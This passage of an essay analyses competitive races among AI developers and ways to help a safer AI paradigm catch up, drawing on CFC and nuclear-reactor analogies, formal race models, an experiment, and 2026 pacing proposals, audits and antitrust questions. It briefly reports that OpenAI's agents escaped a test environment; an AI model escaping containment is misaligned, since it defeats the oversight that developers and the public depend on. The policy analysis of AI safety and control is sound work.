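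CFCs were easier to replace in some uses than in others. Sprays could use hydrocarbons, which were flammable but cheaper. Some electronics companies saved money by changing their processes so that circuit boards no longer needed cleaning. Replacing CFCs in cooling was harder. HFC-134a, the main replacement in cars and household refrigerators, at first cost about three to five times as much per kilogram as the CFC it replaced. It also required different lubricants and some redesigned parts.

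But the refrigerant is a tiny part of the price of a car. If the old refrigerant cost $1.50 per kilogram and an air conditioner held one kilogram, a replacement at five times the price would add only $6. Redesigning the equipment cost more than that. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, starting at $1.37 per pound and reaching $5.35 in 1995, which removed their price advantage.

The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s. It largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more. The substitute HFC-134a was therefore not sold in large quantities when governments signed the treaty. The governments knew that substitutes were technically possible, and the treaty's limits on CFCs gave companies a reason to build factories for the substitutes.

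DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986. In March 1988, after scientists reported that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, it promised to stop making CFCs. American producers had feared a national law that would restrict them but not their foreign competitors, and a treaty would restrict both. CFCs were also a cheap commodity, whereas the substitutes sold for more and few companies had the expertise to make them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasise this commercial motive in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). The new science and the fear of lawsuits also gave DuPont reasons to change course, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

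Customers in rich countries paid for the change through slightly higher prices, mostly during the 1990s. Their governments have also given several billion dollars to a fund that helps developing countries convert their factories. Some producers still cheated. In the 2010s scientists traced new emissions of one CFC largely to eastern China, where foam makers had used it because it was cheaper. HFCs also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down.

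### How light-water reactors kept their lead

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and sustains the chain reaction by slowing neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this design came to dominate even though many people consider it inferior to others. The main reason was that the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines, where its compactness was a great advantage.

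In the 1950s the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, so it turned to the Navy's engineers under Admiral Hyman Rickover. They adapted a naval design and had a plant running at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, less than four years after breaking ground, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, to establish the market. Until then, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

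Supporters of other designs argued that theirs were safer. The large graphite core of some gas-cooled reactors heats up slowly if cooling fails, which gives operators more time. Molten-salt reactors run at low pressure, so a leak is less violent. The measurable disadvantage of these designs was a lack of experience with them, and nobody knows what they would have cost after equal development.

An invented example shows how such a disadvantage can hide a better design. Suppose every reactor type becomes 10% cheaper with each doubling of the number built, and a rival design would cost 20% less than a light-water reactor at the same stage. After 64 light-water reactors and two of the rival type, the rival still costs about 35% more, and no single buyer has a reason to pay for the next few dozen rival reactors. Real reactors did not become steadily cheaper, and in the United States they became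 much more expensive. Experience still brought trained staff, established suppliers, and regulators who knew the design.

The Navy, taxpayers and manufacturers paid to keep light-water reactors ahead for roughly two decades, until utilities were ordering them in large numbers. Public money also supported rival designs, including gas-cooled reactors in Britain and France and the heavy-water reactors Canada still uses. But France switched to light water around 1970, and Britain's later gas-cooled stations suffered long delays and cost overruns. Light-water reactors may therefore have won partly because they were easier to build. The case shows that an early buyer can determine which design wins before anyone knows which is best, but it does not show that the best design lost.

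The nuclear case also weakens Demski's bet that an alarming failure would open the way for a safer system. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, both at light-water plants, regulators mostly demanded extra safeguards on existing reactors, some governments gave up nuclear power, and hardly anyone ordered a different design. An accident can make people willing to pay more for safety, but they may spend the money on fixing existing technology.

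### Where the analogies fail for AI

A cheaper solar panel doesn't make coal more dangerous. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that research in one sector doesn't directly improve the other, which is reasonable for panels and coal plants, and their main results hold even with some sharing of knowledge between sectors. Rival AI paradigms may share much more, including chips, data, training methods and staff. Gerarden estimates that 86% of the extra solar adoption caused by German-induced innovation took place outside Germany. That helped the climate because the panels were clean. If discoveries from a safer AI paradigm spread as widely, some would end up in less safe systems and make them more capable.

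A safer AI may also be a poorer substitute than solar power or the replacements for CFCs. Electricity is the same whatever produces it, and most people don't know or care which gas cools their food. A system that only makes predictions can't replace an agent in every job, so it might need permanent support. LawZero's guardrail makes the dirty technology less harmful without replacing it, and the model leaves out products of this kind.

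Partial replacement may also achieve less in AI. Every coal plant that closes reduces emissions, and the ozone layer can recover despite some illegal CFCs. But a safer AI paradigm that took most of the market would remove little risk if the most capable systems were still built under a different one.

AI developers also have more to lose than DuPont did. CFCs brought in about 2% of its revenue, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend almost entirely on the prevailing paradigm. They might support a ban if they expected to sell the replacement, as DuPont did, but no replacement yet does the same work at a similar price.

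The shortage of time may be the most serious difference. AI improves much faster than solar panels did, so a safer paradigm might not need four decades, but the prevailing paradigm would be improving quickly too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prevailing paradigm is twice as capable for the money and improves by 30% a year, while the safer one improves by 40%. The safer one catches up after about nine years. If its discoveries also raise the prevailing paradigm's rate to 35%, catching up takes about 19 years, and if they raise it to 40%, the safer one never catches up. Holding the prevailing paradigm to 10% a year would shorten the time to about three years.

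## Slowing every developer at once

A safer paradigm would catch up sooner if the prevailing one slowed down, but a developer that slows down alone loses business to the others. A rule that binds every developer avoids this problem. All the safer system's rivals are then under the same restraint, so it can succeed with less capability. Economists have used models of technology races to study when developers would slow down together and what happens if only some do.

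### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model and extend it. Each developer has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the developer down, so its score is

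c − s.

The developer with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a developer thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the follower has 0.6, and the enmity e is 0.5. To win, the follower has to be less safe than the leader by at least 0.2. If the leader's safety is s, the follower's expected value is almost s − 0.2 if it wins and 0.5s if it loses. Winning is better for the follower whenever s is above 0.4, so the leader can't be any safer than that without losing the race. It chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

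A closer race is more dangerous. If the follower's capability rises to 0.7, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%, although the same developer still wins. But if a rule required full safety from both, each would lose the same amount of speed and the leader would stay ahead. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. Both would gain from the rule as long as neither could cheat.

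The model assumes that every developer gives up the same amount of speed for each unit of safety, whereas a safer paradigm would reduce that loss for those who use it. Suppose the follower in the first example gives up only half as much speed for each unit of safety. The leader then has to cut its own safety to about 0.27 to stay ahead, and the risk rises from 60% to 73%. If the leader can use the new method too, the risk falls to 20%. If the follower gives up only a quarter as much speed, the leader does better by letting the follower win, and the follower wins with full safety. So a safer paradigm that is almost good enough to win can make a race more dangerous, unless the leader adopts it.

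Bova and colleagues examine a windfall clause, a promise by every developer to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful. Suppose the winner in the original example gives away half of its prize, and developers value the donated half 80% as much as if they had won and kept it. The leader can then choose a safety of 0.72, which cuts the risk from 60% to 28%. The clause takes effect only if every developer signs it, so nobody has to make the sacrifice alone. However, the winner might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to its promise.

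### When a subsidy for the safer developer does harm

Governments could also influence the race through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, simulated developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance, p, and safety, s, are

p = B X_p^β and s = A X_s^α p^(−θ),

where X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power spent on each. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance.

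If computing power becomes cheaper and a developer buys c times as much for both purposes, the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer doubles its purchases. If θ is 2, odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1, and the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 90% to 86%. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 91%. Cheaper computing power therefore makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if it is less. In the first case, a tax on computing power would slow every developer and reduce the risk.

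Subsidising one developer has less predictable effects. Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious developer as one that thinks safety is expensive and so spends more on it. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the safety-conscious developer is better than subsidising its rival if the two differ greatly, but it can reduce safety if they differ only somewhat.

The explanation is clearest in a related case, where one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. Subsidizing this more careful developer puts pressure on its rival, which cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to spend enough on safety to make up for that. Subsidizing the less careful developer can work better, because it relieves the pressure on the one most tempted to cut corners.

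A large enough subsidy for either developer makes a disaster very unlikely in the simulations. The subsidized developer can spend heavily on safety because its rivals can no longer compete. This result assumes that a more capable system doesn't increase the size of the prize. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims at many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

Jensen and colleagues' warning applies better to Anthropic than to LawZero. Anthropic competes for the same customers as OpenAI and Google, and if it gained a modest advantage, those rivals might become less careful. The researchers note that their analysis does not cover a developer that cares only about safety. LawZero is closer to that description, and its public funding puts little pressure on rivals while it has nothing to sell. That pressure would grow if LawZero built the ChatGPT rival it has considered.

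### When developers would slow down together

These models treat the race as a single decision, but real developers can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as alignment research and institutions improve. If the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

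As an invented example, suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. If the firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 10% a year and they run no risk. If the risk of catastrophe above the threshold is constant, racing forever is worth more to them than keeping pace whenever that risk is below about 10% a year. The firms in this model care only about profit and ignore the harm to everyone else, so they would accept a very high risk even if they could coordinate perfectly.

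At somewhat higher levels of risk, firms race if they expect each other to race, but can pace themselves if they expect each other to do the same. Mutual racing stops being stable only at still higher levels of risk. Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain, but a race would still be possible even if safety research were almost as fast as development at full speed.

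Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could achieve. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is roughly the total risk, by at least

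N r + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. The first term, 0.75%, is three times the discount rate because each laboratory counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds. In the second term, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning commercial leadership, and π is the share of the total value at stake that comes from that leadership. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, this term adds 7.5%. A racing laboratory therefore demands a reduction of about 8.3% for each month of delay, while all three together would accept 0.25%.

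| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One nearly stops, two respond | 35% at the other two | not given | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Four laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

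A laboratory that nearly stops by itself achieves only 27% of the reduction that all three laboratories would achieve by doing the same. This supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause alone, but also shows that one company's restraint has some value.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race. The model also leaves out the money that laboratories earn from customers during the period.

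### How people behaved in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested similar incentives on people. Participants played online in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

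Unsafe choices also put the player's own earnings at risk. A player who won or tied could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. (The 10% group did behave somewhat differently, but the paper contradicts itself on whether those players made more or fewer unsafe choices.)

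The main findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. In the main analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. In the most detailed model, this multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 for a player in an average position who had just chosen safe development. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

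The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one full model (p = 0.048). In another full model, which left out players' first choices, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). The simplest model of race position showed a small effect in the opposite direction. In a separate analysis of the kind the researchers had planned, neither the opponent's last choice nor race position was significant at the 5% level.

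The experiment is consistent with people matching a rival's recklessness, which a common rule could help prevent. It does not show that falling behind causes unsafe choices, and it provides little evidence about catastrophic risks because each player risked only their own money.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

Developers began publicly asking for industry-wide restraint in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that the industry might have to pace AI development while society adapted.

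A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would make one possible if it became necessary.

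Others wanted faster action. In a letter published on 4 September, state lawmakers called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei called for a slowdown that month. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported his call, but policymakers had mixed reactions, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

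In November, Amodei (2026) followed with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The plan would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not get ahead and that AI can be built safely.

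Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own, much shorter wait of 14 days, and that it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Suppose a laboratory takes 120 days to build each model with help from the last one. It would build about three a year without a wait, 2.7 with a 14-day wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller if the laboratory could do other useful work while it waited.

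The White House took a different approach with its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board.

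The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

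Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, audits could reduce risk by making laboratories do more safety work, but the laboratories would respond by racing harder. If each used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%.

### What would help a safer paradigm

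None of these proposals was legally binding in early December 2026. Those that slow the frontier would narrow the gap a safer paradigm has to close, but they wouldn't change how large a gap buyers will tolerate. To make buyers tolerate a larger gap, a measure has to make the less safe system more expensive, harder to insure or unavailable.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Effect on speed | Effect on the tolerated margin |
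|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | None by itself | None |
| White House accord | No | No limit | Small, if buyers or insurers see the audit results |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Slows one company slightly | None |
| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | Only if Congress passes it | Slows every company it covers | None |
| Proposed power to block training | Only if Congress passes it | Could stop the riskiest projects | Potentially large |

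Suppose the prevailing paradigm could produce a system that scores 100, a safer paradigm produces one that scores 70, and buyers will accept a system up to 10% worse than the best available. Then nobody buys the safer system. If the government blocks the training run for the stronger system and the best system it allows scores 75, the safer one is less than 7% behind and can compete, even though buyers' preferences haven't changed.

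This works only if the government blocks training because a system is unsafe and allows the safer system to be trained. A cap on computing power alone doesn't favor a safer design. Audits could matter more than shown in the table if insurers demanded good audit results, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish them.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A joint slowdown could break competition law, because rivals that agree to delay better products may harm their customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

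Public support for the same policy is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a private deal on release dates. American law also gives companies some room to cooperate. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standards instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan would distinguish limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim an exemption would be harmless. When the US Chamber of Commerce surveyed antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

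Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other. It would also bind companies that don't want to slow down. The lawsuit is therefore another reason for developers to prefer a law to a voluntary pact.

### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind developers in China. If American developers were six months ahead and halved their speed while a Chinese rival continued at full speed, the rival would catch up in a year. A domestic slowdown can therefore provide some extra time, but it can't last indefinitely without an international agreement.

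The rival might take longer if it depends on copying American models, since it would have less to copy. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, which help preserve its lead. He welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could give both governments earlier evidence of a shared danger, though it would not slow any developer.

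Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If both governments believed that a disaster would hurt them badly enough, each could have a reason to hold back even if no world authority forced it to. A treaty could add trade penalties for countries that stayed out, as the Montreal Protocol did. But AI research is easier to hide than a chemical factory, and a country that expected to win the race might accept the penalties.

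### Hidden progress

Developers can keep their strongest models secret. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Gan's model, three months of secret progress would raise a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to about 39%, and a year would raise it to 55%. A rule on speed would therefore need inspectors who can see unreleased models and how a company uses its computing power.

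Evaluators inside the companies could do part of this work, and Anthropic has begun to let some in. The same access could help enforce an agreement to keep models' reasoning readable. However, invited evaluators can see only what the company shows them, and the company can ask them to leave. A law could guarantee their access, although a secret project in another country might still escape them.

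In the Armstrong model, transparency about capabilities can lead developers to take more risk, because a leader that discovers a close rival cuts back on safety. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion because their firms can respond to each other over time, so a firm that stops showing restraint can expect its rival to race too. Transparency is therefore most useful when developers also have an agreement or rule to enforce.

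Gan considers an extreme form of transparency in which every laboratory immediately publishes every discovery about capabilities. No laboratory could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the companies published.

### Protection for the companies already ahead

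According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to serve itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The race models give the critics some support. A rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front, and Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' combined payoff without counting what customers lose by waiting. Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but half the budget of a newcomer with $100 million. (The costs and the newcomer's budget are invented.)

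Anthropic's own delays are evidence that it is willing to accept some of the burden, though they don't rule out a commercial motive. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the plan. Investors evidently did not expect it to do the company much harm, but one morning's trading is weak evidence about Anthropic's intentions.

A rule can benefit the companies that propose it and still reduce the risk for everyone else. DuPont expected to profit from the end of CFCs, which still helped the ozone layer. Congress could limit incumbents' advantage by applying the strictest duties only to the most capable systems and by paying for small developers' evaluations.

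### Room for a safer newcomer

A law written for today's language models could shut out the paradigm that advocates of steering want to promote. A limit on large training runs would be especially hard on LawZero, which has to train its predictor from scratch, while an established company could keep improving a model it had already trained. A regulator might also require evidence from a chain of thought or from an agent's performance on long tasks, which a system that only predicts may be unable to provide, even if it is safer.

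A rule about the level of risk would be more neutral than one about a particular architecture or form of reasoning. It would let each developer choose how to show that its system was safe. But the regulator would have to judge unfamiliar evidence, such as LawZero's mathematical argument, and might find it easier to approve a familiar language model with known faults. Nuclear regulators' experience with light-water reactors gave that design a similar advantage.

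Another possible solution comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model. In its pattern of mutual restraint, the leader sometimes waits while the follower continues at full speed, because the risk depends only on the most capable system. A law could likewise exempt developers from the limit until they came near the frontier, which would let a safer paradigm catch up without pushing the frontier forward. The exemption would have to apply to everyone below the threshold, or companies would describe ordinary models as a safer paradigm to qualify. It would be less useful if small systems turned out to be dangerous, or if work on the safer paradigm produced discoveries that the waiting companies could use as soon as the limit rose.
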